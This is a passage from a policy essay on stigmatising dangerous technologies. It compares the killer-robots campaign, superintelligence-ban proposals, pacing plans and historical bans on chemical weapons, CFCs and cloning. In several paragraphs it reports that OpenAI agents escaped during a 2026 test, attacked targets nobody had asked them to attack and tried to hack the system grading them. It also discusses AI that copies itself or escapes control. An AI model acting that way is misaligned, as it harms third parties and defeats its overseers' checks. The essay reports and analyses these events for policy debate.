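The reply is strong, but it doesn't show that the original tactics worked, because the campaign had changed in the meantime. Stop Killer Robots now asks for new law "to ensure human control in the use of force" and warns against technology that reduces people to objects, which is close to what Rosert and Sauer recommended. By late 2025 it was also describing common ground among states on a mix of prohibitions and regulations. The rise in support may owe as much to these changes as to the original tactics. The weapons had also reached the battlefield in Ukraine, which probably persuaded some governments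 regardless of the campaign.

The text that government experts agreed on in September 2026 is a rough test of the scholars' ideas. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), it describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. So the positive obligation reached at least the draft stage, and governments agreed on a description despite the conflicting definitions that Solovyeva and Hynek had collected. Russia still objected in November, though it could no longer plausibly complain that there were no working examples. The confusion about what these weapons are therefore looks more like a convenient excuse than the cause of the deadlock.

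The argument from dignity was less successful. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the draft, and the final version left out the draft's reference to ethical considerations. Appeals to dignity did not persuade the governments whose agreement was hardest to get, though they may well persuade the public, as Rosert and Sauer expected.

Campaigners have only partly taken up the third recommendation. In its August briefing, Stop Killer Robots pointed to Article 8 of the convention, under which any state can propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree, a negotiating conference must be held, and states outside the convention may attend. Human Rights Watch reported that 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate by September, which was nominally enough. Yet in November the majority accepted a weak mandate by consensus. Some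 of these governments presumably want a treaty only if Russia and the United States help to write it, and a different voting rule wouldn't change that.

Human Rights Watch (2022) identified four obstacles in the CCW: the need for consensus, the lack of a common purpose, the absence of deadlines and threats to inclusivity. Rosert and Sauer also attributed the slow progress to consensus, so they and the campaign's defenders disagree less about whether it was an obstacle than about how far better tactics could overcome it.

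### Superintelligence and red lines

Neither pair of scholars discussed a ban on superintelligence or red lines for frontier AI, so applying their findings to these demands is an inference.

The category problem is worse for superintelligence, which is a level of ability and so even harder to identify than a function like autonomy. Companies also approach it by improving the products they already sell. A data centre training a forbidden model would look just like one training a permitted model. Red lines on use largely avoid this problem. A rule that AI must not launch nuclear weapons governs who makes the decision, and it applies to any software, whatever its abilities. But a red line on behaviour, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves, targets a capacity that many different models might have, much as many different weapons can have autonomy.

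The lack of a characteristic injury is also a greater problem for a superintelligence ban, since extinction would leave no survivors to testify. Some red lines are easier to advocate because parents can describe what chatbots did to their children, and people can readily imagine being watched by the police or deceived by a machine. Advocates of a red line against AI that copies itself have no injured people to point to yet.

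"Superintelligence" sounds at least as futuristic as "killer robots", but this is probably becoming less of a weakness. After OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026, the UN Security Council discussed the possibility of people losing control of AI, which makes it harder for diplomats to call the subject premature. Comparisons with The Terminator are still awkward for campaigners against superintelligence. Russell could truthfully say that autonomous weapons have nothing to do with conscious machines that hate people. Campaigners against superintelligence don't predict hatred either, but they do predict machines that escape their makers and may kill everyone, so they can't dismiss the comparison as easily.

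The fourth weakness is also smaller for AI. A more capable weapon may be better at sparing civilians, so technical progress weakened the argument that such weapons are indiscriminate. The campaigners expect more capable AI to be harder to control, so their argument would be weakened by progress in controlling AI, but not by progress in general. The Superintelligence Statement allows for this, since its prohibition would end once there was scientific consensus on safety and control, along with public support.

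That second condition is also the closest frontier AI advocacy comes to the argument from dignity. It implies that a few companies have no right to gamble with everyone's future without people's consent, even if the odds are good, and better engineering can't supply that consent. A red line against AI control of nuclear weapons could rest on a similar principle, that people must answer for a decision to kill millions. If it rested only on the unreliability of today's models, the case for it would weaken as models improved. But what happened to the ethical language in Geneva suggests that such arguments won't persuade reluctant governments by themselves.

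Solovyeva and Hynek's warning about coalitions applies even more strongly to frontier AI advocacy. The alliance behind the Superintelligence Statement includes both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, and even Tegmark and Russell differed over whether it asked for a ban. An opponent could collect conflicting quotations as easily as Solovyeva and Hynek did. The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the marches against data centres make the demand even less clear. Stop Killer Robots is taking the same risk, because it has widened its work from autonomous weapons to other uses of AI in applying force.

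The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines left specific lines out of their text, which postponed the arguments that the killer-robots campaign had in public. Both AI campaigns also do a lot of what Solovyeva and Hynek call grafting, with comparisons to nuclear weapons, germ warfare, new medicines and child safety, so a critic only has to find the weakest comparison to attack.

Consensus voting is hardly an obstacle now, because there are no treaty talks on frontier AI for governments to block. Supporters could choose a forum with majority voting from the start, but the United States and China could still refuse to join. If the campaign's defenders are right that great-power opposition was the main obstacle in Geneva, it is also the most serious problem for a frontier AI campaign, and changing the slogan would not solve it.

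### A duty to keep control

A positive obligation for frontier AI would require developers and governments to keep people in control of the most capable systems. The Global Call has already borrowed the phrase "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch's proposed treaty on autonomous weapons could serve as a model. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that by their nature lack meaningful human control or that target people, and it would impose duties on the users of all other autonomous weapons.

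For AI, the first part would forbid systems that their developers cannot control, and the second would forbid a few uses, such as deciding on a nuclear launch. The third would apply to every other frontier model. It might require developers to name the people who can stop a system, test regularly that it stops, and keep records of their AI agents' actions for outside inspectors to read. For human control to be meaningful, the people who approve an agent's important actions would need enough time and information to refuse.

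The idea doesn't transfer perfectly, because a commander controls a weapon in a particular attack, while millions of people use a popular AI model at once and nobody can watch each conversation. Most of the duty would therefore have to fall on the developer, who controls how the model is trained, what it may connect to and when it is switched off.

Under this approach, legislators could begin without agreeing on what superintelligence is, and a company could comply while still selling its products. Governments also find positive obligations easier to accept than bans. In September 2026, 21 countries called for compulsory testing and incident reports, which are both positive obligations.

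The duty's effect would depend on how strictly regulators applied it. If ControlAI is right that nobody can control a superintelligent system, a strict duty of control would amount to a ban on building one, and companies would resist it as they would a ban. A lax duty might require little more than an employee who clicks "approve". It would also be harder to build a stigma around, since inadequate supervision sounds like a routine compliance problem. Campaigners who want all work on superintelligence to stop would have given up their simplest demand.

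The text agreed in Geneva in September 2026 is a warning about the lax version. It kept the principle of human control, but Human Rights Watch noted that the final changes removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An inspector would need to check those properties to find out whether anyone was really in control.

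## The case against treating general-purpose AI like a weapon

Critics think a ban campaign is unsuitable for AI for several reasons. Some expect AI to spread as electricity did, slowly enough for governments to deal with harms as they appear. Others argue that delaying AI would delay better medicine, and that people would die as a result. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts much of the campaigners' warnings about the danger but wants companies to slow down rather than stop.

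### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for ordinary regulation of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A technology can be normal in their sense and still be important, as electricity was. Electricity barely showed in productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

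They expect AI to take decades too. A company may develop a better model in months, but somebody has to build products with it, and then hospitals and firms have to change how they work. People adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and for good reason. For example, one tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

On this view, AI's benefits and harms come mainly from deployment, so governments should regulate how people use it in each sector, as they did with mining and aviation. Misuse calls for defences outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud, so email filters and secure browsers protect people better than restrictions on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience.

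They also reject the usual comparison with nuclear weapons and instead compare accidents with civilian AI to accidents with nuclear power. Nuclear power never set off an arms race, because a country that built unsafe reactors mostly endangered itself. Their analysis excludes military AI, so they aren't arguing against a treaty on killer robots.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting AI development because it concentrates power. They argue that to keep advanced AI out of dangerous hands, a government would have to put it under central control, and they worry more about what powerful people and companies would do with it than about AI escaping. They would rather make it widely available. They admit that this would be the wrong policy if superintelligence is possible and uncontrollable, and they doubt that any compromise could serve both cases.

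*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. It defines an intervention as extraordinary to the extent that the intervention acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on superintelligence has the first two features, but the bills in London and Washington would at least go through legislatures.

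Critics of the weapon comparison argue that nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI requires no comparable material, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to license new releases and restrict models that anyone can download. Even then, a breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat these controls.

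Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, replied to Andrea Miotti of ControlAI in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. No test separates superintelligence from current AI, he writes, so an effective ban would have to stop all related research and withdraw today's best models. Inspectors couldn't assume that a large data centre was training AI, since it might be streaming films or mining bitcoin. He also argues that AI systems have no goals of their own, so governments should limit what people do with them. Kaplan would welcome a clear international statement against using AI to design deadly viruses, which is close to a red line on use.

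### What the gains of 2026 change

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI progress had become drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found more than 10,000 severe software flaws within hours, though Kaplan suspects that many were the same flaw in different places. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency group.

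None of this refutes the claim that AI changes the economy slowly. Even Thompson, who thinks AI's risks justify extraordinary measures, accepted that growth was average, unemployment was below five per cent and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Narayanan and Kapoor also said in advance that their argument would hold however fast the methods improved. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and finding software flaws does not test either prediction. Kaplan's point that no clear line marks off superintelligence is also unaffected, and steady rapid progress may make such a line harder to draw.

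Other claims by Narayanan and Kapoor look weaker. They expected AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks, as it does at chess, and finding software flaws now looks like one of those tasks. They also expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually. Amodei describes faster growth, though not the single leap they considered unlikely.

The escape of OpenAI's agents is the strongest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They had argued that a badly behaved system would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. But these agents attacked other companies during a test, before any customer had adopted them, so the harm came from development.

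Kaplan, writing the day after the news broke, thought the incident supported his view. OpenAI had disabled safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced hacking, and the model finished its task and reported the results. Amodei, who wrote in September and could draw on an outside investigation, described agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Kaplan could still call this a bug rather than the AI's own goal, but that distinction would matter little to the companies the agents attacked.

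Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further evidence could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a two per cent chance of hitting the earth, until better measurements resolved the question. By that standard, the OpenAI incident should raise their estimate of the risk, though it caused little damage and doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

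Ban advocates have a good reply to the argument for resilience. People usually build resilience by recovering from damage. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites in the internet's early years, that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now, and that governments have funded defences poorly. Society recovered from the early attacks, but it might not recover from losing control of a superintelligence. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published on Substack, grants that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035 but says this isn't the important question.

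Advocates can also answer the objection that rivals would catch up within months. Companies catch up by following a leader, so they would have nothing to match if nobody trained a more powerful model. A ban that bound everyone would deny superintelligence to the large companies too, although whoever enforced it would need considerable power.

The test between the two sides is whether ordinary defences can contain a much more capable system that escapes before anyone has chosen to deploy it. That test may come soon, since Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Narayanan and Kapoor will look right if ordinary security stops agents of that ability once they get loose, but if it fails, regulating uses will have come too late.

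### The cost of waiting

Other opponents of a ban think superintelligence may well be possible and dangerous, but they think doing without it is dangerous too. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Kaplan notes that road accidents kill more than a million people a year, and thinks self-driving vehicles could cut those deaths by 80 to 90 per cent.

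The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about superintelligence, has quantified this concern. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without treatment. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing.

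His simplest model makes these assumptions:

- Without superintelligence, people alive today have 40 years left on average. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30.
- If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live for another 1,400 years or so, because 1 ÷ 0.0007 is roughly 1,400.
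- The world must launch superintelligence now or never, and launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately.
- Only people alive today count, and each year of life is worth the same.

Launching then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 40, the same calculation would put the limit at one in three. The calculation also assumes the choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, which fairly models a permanent ban but not a pause.

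Bostrom's later models allow for waiting while researchers make AI safer. In a simple version that uses his average death rate of one person in 40 each year, waiting a year when the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent raises life expectancy only if safety work cuts that risk below about 18 per cent. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, it has to fall by almost half, to about 2.6 per cent. So even someone who cares only about people alive today should accept a delay when the danger is large and research is reducing it reasonably fast.

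In many of his scenarios, Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the real system. ControlAI would object that this is the most dangerous time to pause, since a system that can escape may do so while researchers study it.

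In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who signed the 2023 pause letter, attacks Bostrom and Amodei for defending acceleration, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

The surgery comparison has an obvious weakness, because humanity, unlike a surgical patient, has not consented to a launch. People's interests also differ. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable.

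The calculation also gives no weight to future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if they count, a lower risk of extinction can justify even very long delays. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a web forum, he cautioned that it left out other factors needed to judge the best timing overall.

Ban advocates' best reply, though, is that people may be able to get much of the medicine without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that if less advanced AI, or ordinary research, produced effective treatments for ageing, the best date to launch superintelligence could be considerably later. If people learned that age-related decline would soon slow by 90 per cent, for example, he says waiting 50 years might make sense. Kaplan's self-driving cars don't need superintelligence either. They would count against a ban only if, as he argues,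 nobody could ban superintelligence without also withdrawing current AI.

The most important facts here are how quickly research reduces the risk and how much of the expected medical progress requires superintelligence. If specialised AI keeps producing cures, a ban would cause far fewer deaths than Bostrom's simple calculation implies. But two people could agree on both and still disagree about a ban if only one of them thinks future generations count.

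### Pacing instead of prohibition

Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He compared looking for the dangers of advanced AI in the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought that the models had become worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He called for "pacing the frontier", the slogan of a letter that AI company employees had published in July.

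In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a halt, calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they could not.

His November essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, summarises its five parts:

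- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, and could block both releases and training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, as supervisors do in banks.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
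- Beyond set levels of capability, companies could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei's proposed law would ban some models until their developers caught up on safety. Unlike the prohibition in the Superintelligence Statement, it would let work continue unless a model failed a requirement.

Anthropic has started to follow a weaker version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It has also postponed initial training of its next model from November until at least January. Amodei considers this a substantial sacrifice, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He describes these measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

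David Sacks, who co-chairs Donald Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to shut out competitors. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits but makers of small custom models cannot. In September he had already told the laboratories that they were free to slow down on their own and that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

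Sacks's complaint about small custom models is weak if the law covers only companies near the frontier. It is stronger for a start-up trying to reach the frontier, which would face the full cost just as it began to compete with Anthropic. Karpf (2026), who wants regulation but doesn't want the industry to police itself, raises a related suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He notes that Amodei's company was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A delay imposed on everyone could help the leader stay ahead.

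Some details of the plan count against the charge. Amodei says states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Neither position would help a company that wanted rules only to keep rivals out. He also rejects Sacks's view that liability is enough. A court can order a company to pay for harm it has caused, but the company can't fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it is worth.

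Critics who worry more about safety think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz calls the safety practices Anthropic wants other companies to copy "still woefully inadequate". Anthropic also encourages those companies to race by competing for the lead.

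Ban advocates can add that pacing works only if evaluators can recognise a dangerous model and developers can fix it. On the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories prove their safeguards before passing each new limit on capability. But they warned that an AI vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", even if it were perfectly aligned. If that is right, a 90-day wait only postpones the problem. The charge of regulatory capture is also harder to make against a ban on superintelligence, because the ban would forbid the largest companies' most ambitious project and leave a small firm's ordinary products alone.

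Pacing is a more modest goal than a ban, but it had not become law either. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement, only the voluntary White House accord.

The choice between pacing and a ban depends on whether safety work can keep up once companies slow down. The evaluators inside Anthropic could provide some evidence. If they keep finding serious faults and the company can fix them within weeks, Amodei's plan will look sufficient. If models pass the tests and then behave dangerously, more tests and longer waits won't help much, and the case for stopping will be stronger. The dispute with Sacks depends more on whether dangerous abilities remain limited to a few expensive models. Safety advocates already warn about smaller models that people can download and customise. If those models become dangerous enough, a law limited to frontier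 companies won't cover them, and extending it will impose the costs on small firms that Sacks objects to.

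## Can stigma hold against a technology with large commercial value?

Pacing would only delay AI companies, while a ban would stop them from building the product they are working hardest on. Nobody gave up anything comparable to get rid of landmines, which were a minor business for the firms that made them. Investors in frontier AI expect a return, more than a billion people use it, and governments count on it for economic growth and military strength. All of these groups have a reason to resist a stigma, and some have the money to fight it.

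How hard an industry will fight a ban, though, depends less on its size than on how much income the ban would take away and how much of that the companies could win back by selling something else. Six earlier attempts to stigmatise a technology differ widely on this point.

### Chemical weapons

The first ban on poison gas failed. Governments agreed at The Hague in 1899 to outlaw asphyxiating gases in war, but in April 1915 German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres, according to EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*. By 1918 gas had killed more than 100,000 people. Revulsion led to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned using gas but not making it, so the major powers kept stockpiling it.

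The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the American chemical industry both stood to lose from even this limited ban. They lobbied so strongly against the Protocol that the Senate did not vote on it for decades, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The United States ratified it only in 1975.

By then the industry had changed its mind. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, explained why in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). Public anger over the use of napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their image. The American Chemical Society dropped its long-standing opposition to the Protocol in 1970. In 1978 the main trade association, whose members owned over 90 per cent of the country's chemical production capacity, began to support a global ban. It saw that opposing a ban would look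 terrible, but its members had also stopped making chemical weapons and had no money at stake. Stigma clearly influenced these companies, but they could easily do without the business.

The resulting treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, had to allow for the peaceful uses that most ingredients of chemical weapons have. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink, turns into mustard agent in a single step. The treaty therefore relies on a general-purpose criterion, which forbids purposes rather than substances. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless somebody makes, keeps or uses it for a purpose the treaty permits. The type and quantity must also fit that purpose, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the OPCW, which enforces the treaty. The Trench, a disarmament website, points out that the rule also covers poisons not yet invented.

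This spared an industry that shipped products worth $292 billion in 1991 in the United States alone. *Industry strongly supports CWC*, a briefing in favour of the treaty, estimated that it would affect about 2,000 American companies, 1,800 of which would only have to tick a box on a form. Staying out of the treaty could have been more expensive, because members would restrict their chemical trade with non-members. The trade association's president estimated that up to $600 million a year in exports was at risk, and complained that senators always seemed surprised to hear him defend the treaty (Remillard (1997), in *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*). Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed the treaty, suggested that the industry supported it in the hope of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran.

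OPCW (2023) announced that by July 2023 the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 members and inspectors had verified the destruction of the last declared stockpile. Its director-general also warned of recent uses of toxic chemicals as weapons. Syrian government forces, for example, dropped chlorine on civilians. No government could ban chlorine itself, because it also purifies drinking water. A rule that allows a chemical only for certain purposes depends on catching people whose purpose has changed.

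### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronic parts. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, replied that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont came to support a ban.

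Companies that bought CFCs began to abandon them before governments acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then proposed phasing out most aerosol uses.

But the stigma hardly spread beyond spray cans. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost spray-can sales. European companies also kept selling CFCs for sprays, and American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. As public interest faded and scientists' forecasts became milder, DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes, which were too expensive to compete.

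The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived the issue, and in September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had a financial reason. The most common CFCs were no longer very profitable. The company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors would be able to make them. Nobody would pay those prices while CFCs were on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986) estimated that alternatives could be ready in about five years if somebody provided the incentives.

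The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required producers to halve CFC output by 2000, and in 1990 governments extended this to a complete phase-out. The market was worth $2.7 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont's executives insisted they had simply followed the science, and one told Congress that nobody had mentioned money in the week when they decided to stop production. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt this account, but they think the treaty needed scientific evidence and public fear of a "hole in the sky" as well as the profit motive.

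WMO, the UN's weather agency, reports that the treaty has phased out more than 99 per cent of the production and consumption of the substances it controls. Most of the ozone layer should recover by about 2040 and the Antarctic part by about 2066, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2026 hole was worse, but NOAA (2026) attributed this to the weather. An exemption for industry is a more lasting problem. Manufacturers may still use ozone-destroying chemicals as ingredients for other products, and leaks of these chemicals are among the emissions that could delay recovery by up to a decade (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026).

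### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Nuclear power was more valuable to the countries that had it, and stigma ended it in only some of them. Austrians voted in 1978 not to switch on a finished plant. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, after Chernobyl, and Germany closed its last in 2023, twelve years after the Fukushima accident. These countries could use coal, gas or imported power instead, and later wind and solar. Plant owners still had valuable property to lose, and in 2021 the German government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation. France, which had little coal or oil of its own, kept its reactors and gets roughly two thirds of its electricity from them.

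Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 9 per cent. It is hard to say how much of this decline stigma caused, because American utilities were already cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, as costs rose and demand slowed. The stigma has also weakened now that governments want low-carbon power. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Microsoft has agreed to buy electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart.

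European opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops was very effective, even though the crops had no proven victims. People had recently learned from mad cow disease to distrust official assurances about food. In the late 1990s, supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products, and the European Union approved no new GM crops for cultivation between 1998 and 2004. EU farmers now grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Most people could easily give up the rest because shoppers saw no benefit in GM food, farmers could plant ordinary seed, and the best-known company to lose sales, Monsanto, was American.

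Outside Europe, farmers grow GM crops on about 200 million hectares. Europe imports millions of tonnes of GM soya a year as animal feed, and shops don't have to label meat from animals that ate it. The stigma kept food labelled as GM away from European shoppers, but Europeans still depend on the technology.

### Fossil fuels and human cloning

Campaigners for fossil fuel divestment, who started on American campuses around 2011, targeted a much richer industry. They hoped that if universities, churches and pension funds sold their shares, oil and coal companies would lose their respectability and then their political influence. By the campaign's own count, more than 1,600 institutions with about $40 trillion in assets have made some commitment to divest. That figure covers everything the institutions own, not just the shares they have sold. Other investors bought those shares, and the world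 burned more fossil fuel in 2024 than in any earlier year.

Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that the ozone treaty was a poor model for climate policy. A few CFC producers stood to gain from a ban, and its costs were spread thinly among users, whereas the costs of preventing climate change would be concentrated and the benefits dispersed. Because they wrote this long before the divestment campaign began, it is better evidence that profit matters than a pattern found afterwards.

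Human reproductive cloning was the opposite case, with almost no business to defend it. Infertile couples already had IVF, and clinics had no cloning income to lose. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, the Council of Europe agreed on a ban within a year, and Britain made human cloning a crime in 2001. Nobody is known to have produced a cloned child. There were no human victims, but so many cloned animals had died or been born deformed that people could easily imagine what might happen to a baby.

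The bans on human reproductive cloning did not restrict most uses of the technology. Companies clone pets and livestock. British law made it a crime to place a cloned human embryo in a woman, but scientists could still apply for a licence to create such embryos for research.

### What the successes have in common

| Target of stigma | Who profited | Substitute | Visible victims | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
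| Chemical weapons | Few firms by the 1970s | Other weapons | Yes | Declared stockpiles gone, some use continues |
| CFCs | A few large producers | Yes, and more profitable | Few, but a frightening image | Over 99 per cent phased out |
| Nuclear power | Utilities, reactor builders | Coal, gas, later renewables | Yes, after accidents | Closed in some countries, reviving in others |
| GM crops in Europe | Seed companies | Ordinary seed | None proven | Hardly grown, but imported as feed |
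| Fossil fuels | Companies, states, most consumers | Partial, improving | Yes, but hard to trace to one company | Record use in 2024 |
| Human cloning | Almost nobody | IVF | None | No known births |

The campaigns against chemical weapons, CFCs and cloning are the three clearest successes. In each case, the companies affected either lost very little or expected to gain. Visible victims seem to matter less than campaigners often assume. Climate change has many, while cloning and GM crops had none, and a frightening picture was sometimes enough to create stigma.

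Moral pressure also needed help from law. Consumer pressure got CFCs out of American spray cans, but refrigerators kept using them until a treaty phased them out. Stigma against nuclear power and GM crops took hold only in some countries, and the industries continued in others.

Six cases can't prove much. They are famous, and their outcomes were known before they were chosen, so a different selection might suggest a different pattern. Low profits and good substitutes also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which mattered. The most important counterexample is slavery, which was enormously profitable and which a movement built largely on moral condemnation helped to end. But that took generations, and Britain paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, while the United States fought a civil war.

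At most, these cases show that stigma is much more likely to hold when an industry can keep most of its income. By that measure, frontier AI looks more like fossil fuels than chemical weapons.

### Stigmatising superintelligence but not useful AI

Ban advocates hope to stigmatize building superintelligence without stigmatizing useful AI. A chemist can be proud of making medicines but ashamed of making nerve gas. Perhaps an engineer could likewise be proud of building a model that helps doctors but ashamed of building one meant to outperform all of humanity.

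The general-purpose criterion looks like a ready-made legal form for this. A faithful copy would be quite strict, because a developer would have to show that each very large training run had a permitted purpose and an appropriate size.

However, the danger the campaigners describe doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. A company that improves its ink solvent won't produce mustard gas by accident, but a company that trains a model to write better software might, if the campaigners are right, produce a system that nobody can control. One training run can serve both purposes, and the developer could honestly declare the harmless one.

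The chemical weapons rule about quantity would help a little more. An ink factory can use only so much solvent, so a huge stock is suspicious. But a larger AI training run usually makes a more useful product, so a company could justify almost any size by pointing to its customers. A government could set a limit on size, but that would ban larger models whatever their purpose, and the chemical weapons rule would no longer be much of a precedent.

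The criterion also won the industry's support because it left ordinary products on sale. A ban on superintelligence, however, might forbid the next models, from which AI companies expect much of their future income.

A purpose rule fits some narrower projects better. If a team trains a model to design deadly viruses, colleagues can recognise that aim and reject it. The same could be true of a programme meant to let AI improve itself without human supervision, although AI companies already use their models for ordinary research. Campaigners could also stigmatise companies that openly say they are building superintelligence, but those companies might just stop using the word.

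Cloning suggests another approach. The same technique made embryos for research and for reproduction, so British law drew the line at a later step. For AI, that step might be releasing a model or connecting it to the internet. But this works only if the system is safe until then, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

Campaigners can draw a more cynical lesson from the ozone treaty, which is to look for companies that would profit from a ban. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances "coalitions of the green and the greedy". Firms that sell specialised AI for medicine or engineering might join one, provided they don't depend on frontier models. David Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting something similar when he calls its plan for pacing "regulatory capture". DuPont's case suggests that a company can profit from a rule still worth having. It also supports part of Sacks's complaint, because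 small CFC producers, especially in developing countries, were the main losers.

### Geoffrey Miller's moral backlash

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks stigma could slow AI well before any treaty does. He made the argument in a May 2023 entry to an essay contest on the chance that somebody would build AGI by 2043. He wrote that an angry public could cut off AI's money and talent, and that forecasters concentrate on technical difficulty and assume both will keep flowing.

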